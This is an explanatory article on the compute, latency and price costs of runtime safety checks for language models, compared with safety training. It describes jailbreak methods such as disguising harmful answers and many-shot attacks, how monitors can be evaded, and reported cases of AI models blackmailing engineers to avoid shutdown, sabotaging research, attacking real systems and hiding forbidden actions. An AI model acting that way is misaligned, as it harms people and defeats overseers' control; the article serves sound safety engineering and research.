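# The compute and latency cost of runtime self-correction as a safety layer

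## What runtime self-correction is, and how it differs from training

Runtime self-correction is a way of making a language model safer while people are using it. The model produces an answer, the same model or a monitor attached to it judges that answer, and the system then revises, blocks or reports it. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, do not change. The main alternative is training-time alignment, in which the developer changes the weights before release so that the model behaves well on its own. Training uses computing power before release, while a runtime check uses it on every request and often makes the user wait longer, so anyone who runs a model for the public has to decide how much checking to do.

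### One harmful request in two systems

Suppose a user types "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" into a chatbot trained to refuse such requests. The model writes a short refusal. Because no other process runs, the refusal takes no more compute or time than any other answer of its length.

Suppose a chatbot that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse gets the same question. It drafts a reply recommending an app that will log the user in. The system holds the draft back and asks the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in it. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The system then asks for a rewrite, and the model produces a reply that advises against the idea. Only this last reply reaches the user. The example comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), although their team at the AI developer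 Anthropic used the process to make training data, not to protect a live product.

Both users read much the same answer. But the trained chatbot wrote only one text, while the checked chatbot wrote three, and its user had to wait for all of them. The checked chatbot also does this when people ask how to reset their own router, because it has to check every draft to identify the harmless ones.

The extra work gives the system a second chance to catch a harmful answer. Attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the wifi attack as homework for a security course. If the disguise works, the trained chatbot sends the instructions straight to the user, while in the checked system the judge can still block them. But a disguise that works on the model once may work again when the model reviews its own draft. Attackers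 can also disguise the answer. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes attacks in which the model referred to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a check that examined only the output.

### Measuring cost and accuracy

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, so the wifi question is roughly 13 tokens long. A model's size is its number of parameters, also called weights, and a larger model generally needs more computing power for each token. The parameters stay the same from one request to the next, but while processing each token the model also computes activations, which are intermediate numbers that depend on the text it is processing. The system normally discards the activations after use, but a check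 can read them first.

A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that the chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while the speed at which the chip can fetch data from memory limits decode. So a check that reads a long conversation and writes one word has very different compute and latency demands from one that reads little and writes three paragraphs.

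The two phases are connected by the KV cache, a store of intermediate results. Each new token depends on everything before it, so without the cache the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. The cache can also be reused for later requests that begin with the same text. The serving program vLLM, for example, divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses the stored results for blocks already in the cache.

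The protected model is the model whose answers or actions a check examines. If it also does the checking, it can reuse its cache of the conversation, as long as the checking instruction comes after the conversation. If the instruction comes first, the text begins differently and the model has to process the conversation again. A separate monitor with different weights cannot use the protected model's cache, so it has to process everything from the first word, although it may be a much smaller model and therefore use less compute per token.

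Users notice two kinds of delay. The first, time to first token, is how long they wait before the answer starts to appear, and *VPP* (2026) attributes most of it to reading the prompt. The second is the delay between tokens, which determines how fast the text scrolls. If a system holds back the whole draft until it passes a check, the user's first token arrives only after the model has finished the draft and the check is complete.

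A check's overhead is the extra compute it uses, as a percentage of what the protected model uses without the check. Its accuracy has two measures. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a check that flags 80 of them and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, but more than half of its 179 flags are still wrong.

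### Five kinds of runtime check

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, splits any correction system into three roles: a language model that produces an output, a critic that gives feedback on it, and a refiner that repairs it. One model can play all three roles, or the critic can be a separate program. The feedback can be a number or a written comment. A number is enough to decide whether to block an answer, but it gives the refiner very little information about what to fix.

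In critique and revision, the method used in the wifi example, one model usually takes all three roles. The method needs only some instructions, with no extra model or training, and it can save an answer that is harmful in one part and useful in the rest. However, the model has to generate a lot of text.

A model that reasons before answering writes out its thoughts about the request, including whether it is safe to help, before it begins the answer. Given the wifi question, it might note that the network belongs to somebody else and decline without first drafting the harmful reply. Generating the reasoning tokens takes compute and time, and the model may not follow its reasoning when it answers. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that appear cautious in their reasoning and then give an unsafe answer.

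Classifiers and probes check text without rewriting it. A classifier is a model that scores a text as harmful or harmless. It might read the wifi question, the reply or both together, and the system blocks the exchange if the score is too high. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations instead of its text. The protected model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set out to exploit this saving in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Developers can also combine the two in a cascade, where a check that uses little compute screens everything and passes what it flags to one that uses more. The first check can flag too much because a flag leads to a closer look rather than an immediate refusal.

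In self-report, a model assesses the conversation after it has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, prompt this by appending a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. The model reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should look at it, and whether the model refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The conversation is already in the KV cache, so the model reads only the new instruction and writes a few tokens. The report comes too late to change or stop the answer, but it is useful for finding people who misuse the model and attacks that other checks missed.

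Some monitors examine the actions of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Checking the text alone is not enough, because an agent asked to break into a neighbour's network could carry out the attack without writing anything a text filter would flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

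The boundaries between these kinds are loose. OpenAI's agent monitoring contains probes, and some systems fit none of the five exactly. Xu and colleagues, for example, put a separate defender in front of the protected model. It reads each request and either blocks it or attaches a written risk report, which the protected model reads before the request. The defender works like a classifier, but its report is also an input to the protected model's reasoning.

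### Why separate monitors belong in the comparison

Pan and colleagues distinguish feedback that a model gives itself from feedback that comes from outside, and a separate classifier is not, strictly speaking, self-correction. The distinction matters less for budgeting, because both kinds of check use the same chips, and either one makes the user wait longer if it has to finish before the answer appears. They are also partly substitutes, since the model has nothing to revise if a classifier has already blocked the wifi reply.

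Monitoring uses enough compute to make the competition real. In August 2026, OpenAI announced expanded monitoring of its models' written reasoning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Constantin (2026) reported the overhead in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A company that already uses that much extra compute on one layer of monitoring will look hard at a proposal for another. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions the same pressure. The company's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens while limiting both compute overhead and the number of harmless users they affect.

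Outside checks may also improve quality. Pan and colleagues point out that external feedback helps most with errors the model would not detect on its own. A model that misses an error in its draft may miss it again on a second reading, and a third does not obviously help.

### What training does instead

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. Developers add those tendencies through further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

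They began with supervised fine-tuning, or training a model to imitate examples. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the dataset for this step held about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 other prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. They then had the language model answer about 31,000 more prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

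Like the critic in a runtime check, the reward model evaluates answers, but it is used only during training. Once deployed, InstructGPT generates answers without it, so evaluation adds no compute or latency to each response.

Xu and colleagues distinguish training from a runtime check using a protected model $M$ with parameters $\theta$ and a user's request $x$. Training replaces $\theta$ with new parameters $\theta'$, and from then on the answer is $M(x; \theta')$. A runtime check leaves $\theta$ unchanged and wraps the model in a defender $D$, so the user receives $D(x, M)$. Any compute and latency that $D$ adds recur with every request.

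A business that rents a model over the internet usually cannot change the model's weights freely, so runtime checks may be the only protection it can add. Pan and colleagues list two more obstacles to training: the feedback may not exist yet when the model is trained, and it must be in a form that a training algorithm can optimise, such as a score. Xu and colleagues add that retraining is expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new jailbreaks. Changing a classifier's threshold or a checking instruction is much faster than retraining.

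The large developers use both training and runtime controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment training alongside sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off computing environment), blocking safeguards, and monitoring. Training now covers more than refusing bad requests. In tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then concluded that its safety training needed to improve.

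### Constitutional AI: the same loop, paid for once

The critique-and-revision loop has also been used in training. In 2022 Bai and colleagues used it to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, each with an instruction to criticise a reply and another to revise it, and called the collection a constitution. Then they gave a model trained only to be helpful many prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The model drafted an answer, criticised it under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. It then repeated the critique and revision on the rewritten version, for four rounds in all.

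Up to this point, the procedure is the same as the one the checked chatbot runs for its user. But the researchers then paired each original prompt with its revised answer, left out the draft and the critique, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The new model learned to answer the wifi question directly with the reply that advises against it.

A reinforcement-learning stage followed. A model compared pairs of answers and picked the less harmful one according to a principle from the constitution. These choices replaced the human rankings of harmlessness used in RLHF, but humans still ranked answers for helpfulness.

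For training, Bai and colleagues used 182,831 provoking prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. Four critiques and four revisions for each prompt come to about 1.46 million generated texts. A live service that ran one critique and one revision on every request would generate as many after about 731,000 requests, and would add two more with each further request. This comparison somewhat understates the compute used in training, because it leaves out fine-tuning and the reinforcement-learning stage.

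When the researchers inspected the answers, they found that the first revision nearly always removed most of the harm and that later rounds helped less visibly. An automatic scorer trained on human preferences gave the answers higher harmlessness scores with each round, but lower helpfulness scores. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made answers from small models worse and hardly changed those from large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions still tended to improve on the drafts. The extra step matters little when the loop is used to produce training data, and the researchers kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. In a live loop, skipping the critique could reduce latency, because the user would wait for two texts instead of three. The models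 date from 2022, however, and a current model's critiques may improve the answers enough to justify the delay.

The drawback of correcting the model only during training is that it learns from corrections to prompts the researchers collected, and must then generalize to requests nobody anticipated. A runtime loop checks the model's actual draft, whatever the prompt.

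## How to work out what a check costs in compute and waiting time

The compute a check uses depends mainly on the size of the model that runs it and how many tokens that model reads and writes. The waiting time depends almost entirely on how many tokens it writes. A check can therefore use little compute but add a long wait, or the reverse, so it helps to work out both before adopting one.

### Two operations per parameter

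A language model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process a token, whether it is reading the token or writing it. This is because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to estimate training compute. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts only the active parameters, which are the ones a given token passes through.

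The rule gives a quick formula for overhead. Suppose the protected model has $N$ active parameters and processes $T$ tokens without the check, and the check puts $t$ tokens through a model with $n$ active parameters. Then

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{n\,t}{N\,T}$$

A protected model with 100 billion active parameters, for example, might receive a 1,500-token prompt and write a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second. That speed is realistic for a large model, since Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Each token takes 200 billion operations, so the 2,000-token exchange takes 400 trillion. Every 20 extra tokens that the same model processes add 1% to that total.

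In one round of critique and revision, the model reads a 50-token instruction, writes a 200-token critique, reads another 50-token instruction and writes a 500-token revision. If the system keeps the KV cache, the model processes only these 800 additional tokens, which takes 40% more operations. If the system discards the cache, the model has to reprocess all the earlier text at each step. It then processes 2,250 tokens to produce the critique and 2,800 to produce the revision, or 5,050 in all, and the overhead rises to about 250%.

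In both cases the model writes 700 tokens on top of the original 500, an increase of 140%. The draft takes 10 seconds to write and the critique takes 4. If the system shows only the revision, the user sees the first word after about 14 seconds instead of less than one, and the last word after 24 seconds instead of 10.

Other checks need far fewer operations. A separate classifier with 5 billion parameters has to process all 2,000 tokens, but each token takes a twentieth of the work it would take on the full-sized model. A short self-report, with a total of 30 tokens for the instruction and output, runs on the full-sized model but can reuse the cache. A probe needs fewer operations than either.

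| Check | Tokens processed | Active parameters | Operations | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the exchange itself) | 2,000 | 100 billion | 400 trillion | – |
| Critique and revision, cache kept | 800 | 100 billion | 160 trillion | 40% |
| Critique and revision, cache discarded | 5,050 | 100 billion | 1,010 trillion | about 250% |
| Separate classifier | 2,000 | 5 billion | 20 trillion | 5% |
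| Self-report, cache kept | 30 | 100 billion | 6 trillion | 1.5% |

### What the rule leaves out

The $2N$ rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives the compute for one more token as about $12d^2 + 2nd$ per layer, where $d$ is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and $n$ is the number of tokens so far. The $2N$ rule already counts the $12d^2$ term, so attention increases the rule's estimate by a fraction of $n/(6d)$.

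A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 96 billion parameters, close to the size of the model in the example. After 2,000 tokens, attention adds about 3% to the compute for each new token, which is small enough to ignore. After 60,000 tokens, it doubles the compute. An agent can easily build up a record that long over hours of work, and the simple rule would then give only half the compute needed to check it.

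The rule also ignores the time a chip spends fetching data. Before a chip can multiply anything by the model's parameters, it has to fetch them from memory. Providers therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, so that one fetch serves them all. For the simplest case, one chip and short texts, Erdil gives the time to write a token as

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{wN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

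where $w$ is the number of bytes that each parameter takes up, $B$ is how many bytes the chip can fetch per second, $C$ is how many operations it can do per second, and $b$ is the number of requests in the batch. The left-hand term is the time for fetching and the right-hand term is the time for arithmetic. On an Nvidia H100 chip with one-byte parameters, the two are equal at about 300 requests. In smaller batches the arithmetic finishes early and the chip waits for its memory.

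Batching has limits. Users share the model's weights, but the chip also has to fetch a separate KV cache for each user, as imec's *What is your GPU* points out. These caches also fill memory. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that one user's 64,000-token conversation on Llama-405B needs 15.75 GB of cache. Thirty-two such users need 504 GB, more than the model itself. Keeping a conversation in the cache until a check has finished saves operations but uses memory that could have served another user.

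Reading a token takes less time than writing one, because the machine fetches the model's weights only once to read the whole prompt. *Inference Arithmetic* works through the timing for a model with 69 billion parameters that serves 64 users together. The model reads a 1,024-token prompt in 36.6 milliseconds, but needs 12.75 milliseconds for each token it writes. For the user, a written token takes about 350 times as long as a read one. Because the machine writes for all 64 users at once, a written token uses between five and six times as much machine time as a read one.

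If the same ratio holds in the running example, critique and revision with the cache kept would add about 93% to the machine time, although they add only 40% to the operations. Someone who budgets for chips by counting operations would therefore buy too few.

Using a smaller model reduces compute more than it reduces waiting time. Erdil finds that the time a conventional model takes to write each token grows roughly with the square root of its parameter count, if the provider serves it as fast as is practical. By this rule, a monitor with 5 billion parameters uses a twentieth of the operations per token that a 100-billion-parameter model does, but writes only about four and a half times as fast. It would still take nearly a second to write a 200-token critique. To make a check fast, the designer has to cut the number of tokens the monitor writes, ideally to one or none.

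### Why money follows generated tokens

Companies that rent models by the token pay list prices, which are also higher for writing than for reading. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices, but $0.20 for cached input. A written token costs five times as much as a newly read one, and 100 or 200 times as much as a cached one, depending on the provider. The five-to-one ratio is close to the ratio of machine time in the previous calculation, so it probably reflects real costs and not just pricing strategy.

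At OpenAI's prices, the exchange in the example costs 3.2 cents without a check, with 1.2 cents for the prompt and 2 cents for the answer. Critique and revision add about 3 cents if the cache covers everything the model has already processed, which nearly doubles the bill. The 700 tokens the model writes during the check account for 2.8 of those 3 cents. Without the cache, the check costs 6.3 cents, about twice as much as the exchange itself. For a service with a million such requests a day, the check adds about $30,000 a day with the cache and $63,000 without it. These figures leave out OpenAI's charge for putting text into the cache, which is $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes.

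Caching matters more in long conversations. To review a 60,000-token agent record, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to read the whole record, which would cost 48 cents at the full price but only 2.4 cents from the cache. For very short checks, even the cached text can be a large part of the price. The 30-token self-report costs at most 0.2 cents, including 0.08 cents for the 2,000 cached tokens before it.

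Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 doubles the price and runs up to 2.5 times as fast, which would cut the 14-second wait to 5.6 seconds at best. OpenAI discounts eligible background requests by 30% from its standard price for a two-hour completion window and by 40% for an eight-hour one. A check that runs after the user already has the answer could use such a discount.

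A developer that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity instead. Its costs are lower than list prices but have a similar structure. Faster output also costs more, because providers often have to use smaller batches to generate text faster, so fewer users share each fetch of the weights.

### Measured delays for reflection and reasoning

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) measured how much time and money extra rounds of self-correction take. They gave ten models four kinds of task: maths problems, database queries, judging whether film reviews were positive, and translation. Each model answered and then reconsidered its answer zero, one or three times. The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning budgets of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, which limit how many tokens the model may use for thinking before it answers.

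Sonnet 3.7 solved 74 of the 100 maths problems with no reflection, 86 after one round and 88 after three, so the last two rounds together added only two correct answers. With the larger reasoning budget it solved 93, but each problem took 27.9 seconds and cost 2.24 cents. The smaller budget took about as long as one round of reflection and was less accurate. The larger budget was therefore the most accurate option if the user could wait almost half a minute, and one round of reflection was the better choice for a shorter wait.

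The other tasks gave different results. On database queries, Sonnet 3.7 took three rounds of reflection and more than 35 seconds to reach 71% accuracy, while Amazon's smaller Nova Lite reached 74% with one round in about 3 seconds. Both reasoning budgets were faster and cheaper than three rounds on this task, but less accurate. In translation, one round made most of the Nova models worse. None of these tasks involved harmful content. A safety check that generates a similar amount of text should cause similar delays, but the gains in accuracy may not carry over. The models are also more than a year old now.

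In the study's main experiments, the models reprocessed the whole conversation in every round. Butler and colleagues suggested in a workshop version of the paper that caching could cut both cost and delay by a factor of ten. When they tested it on a database question with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, caching made three rounds up to 28% cheaper but hardly any faster. They suspected that loading the stored cache took about as long as the computation it replaced.

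The timings in *Inference Arithmetic* suggest that reading accounts for little of the wait. On the machine in that calculation, the 100-billion-parameter model would need about 0.2 seconds to reread everything before starting the revision, while writing the draft and the critique takes 14 seconds. A cache can therefore greatly reduce the compute a check uses without making the check noticeably faster.

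### Classifiers with 200 milliseconds to decide

Some services can't wait a full second for a check. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a classifier that Airbnb uses to check whether content breaks its rules on pricing and payment transparency. Content can't go online until the classifier has scored it, so the score has to arrive within 200 milliseconds. The system handles thousands of these requests a minute.

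The Airbnb engineers compared several models on 10,000 examples. They measured quality with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) and has a maximum of 1. A small open model, Gemma4-E2B, scored 0.563 as released. After training on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples, it scored 0.902, about as good as the best commercial models. The trained model returned half its answers within 35 milliseconds and 99% within about 85. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned half of theirs within about 900 milliseconds, and their slowest 1% took several seconds.

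The large models were slow even with little reasoning, and more reasoning didn't noticeably improve their results. A detailed 2,700-word prompt raised their scores by one to three points but made them slower and 20 to 40% more expensive.

At thousands of requests a minute, the commercial models cost about a hundred times as much as the single chip that runs the small classifier. But a rented chip costs the same when idle, so the commercial models are cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. A company with little traffic may therefore save money by using a large model, if its users can wait.

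Airbnb's task is narrower than screening a chatbot, which must handle many kinds of harm and people who work hard to disguise them. The benchmark is good evidence about speed and cost, but little evidence about how well a model of this size would resist jailbreaks.

Developers who don't want to train their own classifier can now use decision models, which are commercial products for fast and cheap classification (Husain and Saha, 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*). One of these, TypeSafe's Jev, returns a probability rather than a written verdict. In the Airbnb test, it was the most accurate ready-made model that responded in under 100 milliseconds.

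### The average delay of a cascade

A cascade can combine a fast classifier with a slow model. If the first check takes $L_1$, the second takes $L_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of requests, the average delay is

$$L_1 + p\,L_2$$

Suppose Airbnb's small classifier screened every request and sent 5% of them to one of the large models. If we use the median delays as averages, the formula gives an average of 35 + 0.05 × 900 = 80 milliseconds, which is within the limit of 200. But the 5% sent to the large model would take about 935 milliseconds, more than four times the limit, while the rest would take about 35.

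Many of the people who have to wait have done nothing wrong. If a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and the first check has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, it passes on

$$p = hr + (1-h)f$$

If 1% of requests are harmful, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%, then $p$, the share of requests that go through the slow check, is 1.79%. The average delay falls to 51 milliseconds, but more than half of those requests are harmless.

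Engineers often also report the 99th percentile, the delay that only one request in a hundred exceeds. It reveals the long delay for flagged requests if the first check flags more than 1% of requests. If the check flags 0.5%, or 5,000 of a million daily requests, the 99th percentile may look excellent even though users still wait almost a second for every flagged request. Anyone judging a cascade should therefore ask for the delay of flagged requests separately.

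The same formula applies to critique and revision if the model rewrites only the drafts in which it finds a fault. If it finds faults in 5% of drafts, the overhead in the running example falls from 40% to about 14% with the cache kept, and the average time to a complete answer falls from 24 seconds to 14.5. But every user still waits 14 seconds for the first word, even if the draft is harmless.

For agents, the average is more informative because the delays add up over many steps. If the cascade adds an average of 80 milliseconds per step, a 100-step agent run takes about 8 seconds longer. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the run has a 99.4% chance of triggering the slow check at least once.

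## What training achieves first, and when paying once beats paying every time

A runtime check is worth adding only if it prevents harm that training would not have prevented. A developer that controls its model's weights should therefore first ask how much misbehaviour good training removes and what that training costs. The answer depends a good deal on whether the developer already knows which misbehaviour to look for.

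### Training Claude not to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, but the models were acting as agents with tools in the tests where the blackmail occurred. The researchers think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on its pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

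Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three fictional scenarios in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. To their surprise, the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its role and values, and deleted the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant more often explained why it would not do the harmful thing. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

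A dataset of only 3 million tokens worked equally well. It contained conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so it looked very little like the test. Claude drafted each reply, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution, and rewrote it, much as in Constitutional AI. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. Nearly all the benefit came from a single round of self-correction, which Claude performed while preparing the data and never had to repeat for a user.

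This kind of training takes very little compute. It needs about $6N$ operations per token, three times as many as reading, because the chips also have to work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the running example, one pass over 3 million tokens takes 1.8 million trillion operations. Critique and revision with the cache kept takes 160 trillion operations per request, so about 11,000 requests use as much compute as the training. A service with a million requests a day would handle that many in about a quarter of an hour.

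Writing the data does not cost much either. Even if Claude had generated five tokens for every one in the final dataset, 15 million output tokens would cost $600 at current flagship prices. Finding out which data to write costs more. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many dataset variants was one of the most important parts of their work. Each variant needs a training run, an evaluation and somebody to interpret the result.

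### How far the improvement carries over

The researchers also ran an automated audit, which tests for a wider range of misbehaviour, because a model could score low on the three scenarios just by learning to recognise them. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on the small advice dataset had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour of the models compared. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

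Training on other material that never mentioned the test scenarios also helped. In one experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

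Nearly seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, even though these models had all been through safety training.

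The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. *Teaching Claude Why* itself reports signs that training can have narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character and not to the model as a whole. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which two models were first trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then given identical alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values, so the examples in a fine-tuning dataset evidently do not determine on their own what a model will learn from them.

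So good training can remove most of a failure that the developer has found and can measure. It gives much weaker assurance about failures nobody has looked for, and a runtime check can add the most there. But runtime checks can miss failures too. Lindsey warns that monitors which read a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

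### Runtime methods compared with changed weights

A few researchers have tested both approaches on the same task. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start with two scoring models. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, one gives a score $r(x,y)$ for helpfulness and the other a score $c(x,y)$ for harm. The system combines them into a single score:

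$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$$

The number $\lambda$ determines how much helpfulness the system will give up to avoid one unit of harm. The developer sets a limit on average harm and uses a small set of sample prompts to find the $\lambda$ that just meets it. This search is quick because, in theory, raising $\lambda$ never increases average harm, so the developer knows to raise $\lambda$ if harm is above the limit and can lower it if harm is below.

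The researchers used the combined score in several runtime methods. The most effective was best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ complete answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. It beat methods that steer the model token by token, and its balance of helpfulness and harmlessness approached that of fine-tuned models.

That near-tie is expensive. If the model in the running example writes eight answers instead of one, it generates 3,500 extra tokens, an overhead of 175% before counting the two scoring models' computation. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, the extra tokens cost 14 cents, compared with 3.2 cents for the whole exchange without the check. The model can generate the answers in parallel, so the user does not wait eight times as long, but still sees nothing until all eight are finished and scored. The guarantee covers only average harm across all requests,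 so a single answer can still be very harmful, and $\lambda$ may be wrong if real users' prompts differ from those in the sample.

Fine-tuning can also damage safety. Companies often adapt a general model to a special task, and the adapted model may stop refusing unsafe requests, losing much of the protection that the original developer trained into it. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the share of test requests that got an unsafe answer. It reached 80% for models fine-tuned to write code, 47% for mathematics and 8% for medicine.

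EnchTable repairs the damage by editing the weights directly. It uses an aligned model with the same architecture as the damaged one to identify the weight changes that make a model safe. It then adds those changes to the damaged model, scaling them down where they would interfere with the special task. The company can do this without the original training data and without retraining the adapted model. A simpler version, which adds the safety changes without adjusting for interference, left the medical model with an unsafe rate of 23%, higher than before the repair.

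Wu and colleagues compared EnchTable, which edits a model's weights, with six other weight-editing methods and two runtime methods, and found that it gave the best combination of safety and usefulness. On medical questions, its unsafe rate was 0.2% and its utility score was 0.738, compared with 4.8% and 0.569 for the best earlier method. Since the edited model is no larger than before, each answer takes the same compute as it did without the edit.

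A runtime defence sometimes adds so little compute and latency that it can compete with training. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then asks one more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that each example moves the model's activations a little further from the region where it would refuse. Their defence, SafeEnd, pushes the activations back by adding one fixed example, a harmful request with a clear refusal, after the user's question.

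SafeEnd substantially reduced the success of four attacks that work through the conversation's context, while preserving the models' general abilities. It needs no access to the weights, so the researchers could use it on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as two small open models. They could test the competing trained defences only on the open models. If the added example is 100 tokens long, it increases the compute in the running example by 5% and costs 0.08 cents. The model only has to read it, which takes a few milliseconds.

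When the developer can change the weights, these results favour doing so over generating several answers for every request. The comparison with short checks is much less clear. SafeEnd also targets one family of attacks, whereas a training run can address many kinds of failure at once.

### The break-even point

If training has a fixed cost $F$ and a check costs $c$ per request, the two cost the same after

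$$n = \frac{F}{c}$$

requests. Suppose a training effort costs $200,000. At $150 an hour, the rate that Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid their human researchers, that would buy about eight months of one person's time and leave nothing for chips. A check at $0.0002 a request costs as much after a billion requests, and one at $0.02 after ten million.

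The table applies the formula to the checks quantified so far, for a service that handles a million requests a day. It leaves out the scoring models used in best-of-eight sampling.

| Check | Cost per request | Requests to reach $200,000 | Time at a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cheap check | $0.0002 | 1 billion | 2.7 years |
| One added example of 100 tokens | $0.0008 | 250 million | 8 months |
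| Self-report, cache kept | $0.002 | 100 million | 100 days |
| Moderately expensive check | $0.02 | 10 million | 10 days |
| Critique and revision, cache kept | $0.03 | 6.7 million | 1 week |
| Best of eight answers | $0.14 | 1.4 million | 1.4 days |

A small company with 1,000 requests a day would take more than 18 years to spend $200,000 on critique and revision, so the runtime check is cheaper for it than training.

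The fixed cost of training recurs when developers replace their models. If the service in the table changes models every six months, each training effort covers about 180 million requests, and training is cheaper than a runtime check only if the check costs more than about 0.11 cents per request. A separate classifier may work with the new model with little change, but a probe will probably need retraining because it reads activations specific to the old model.

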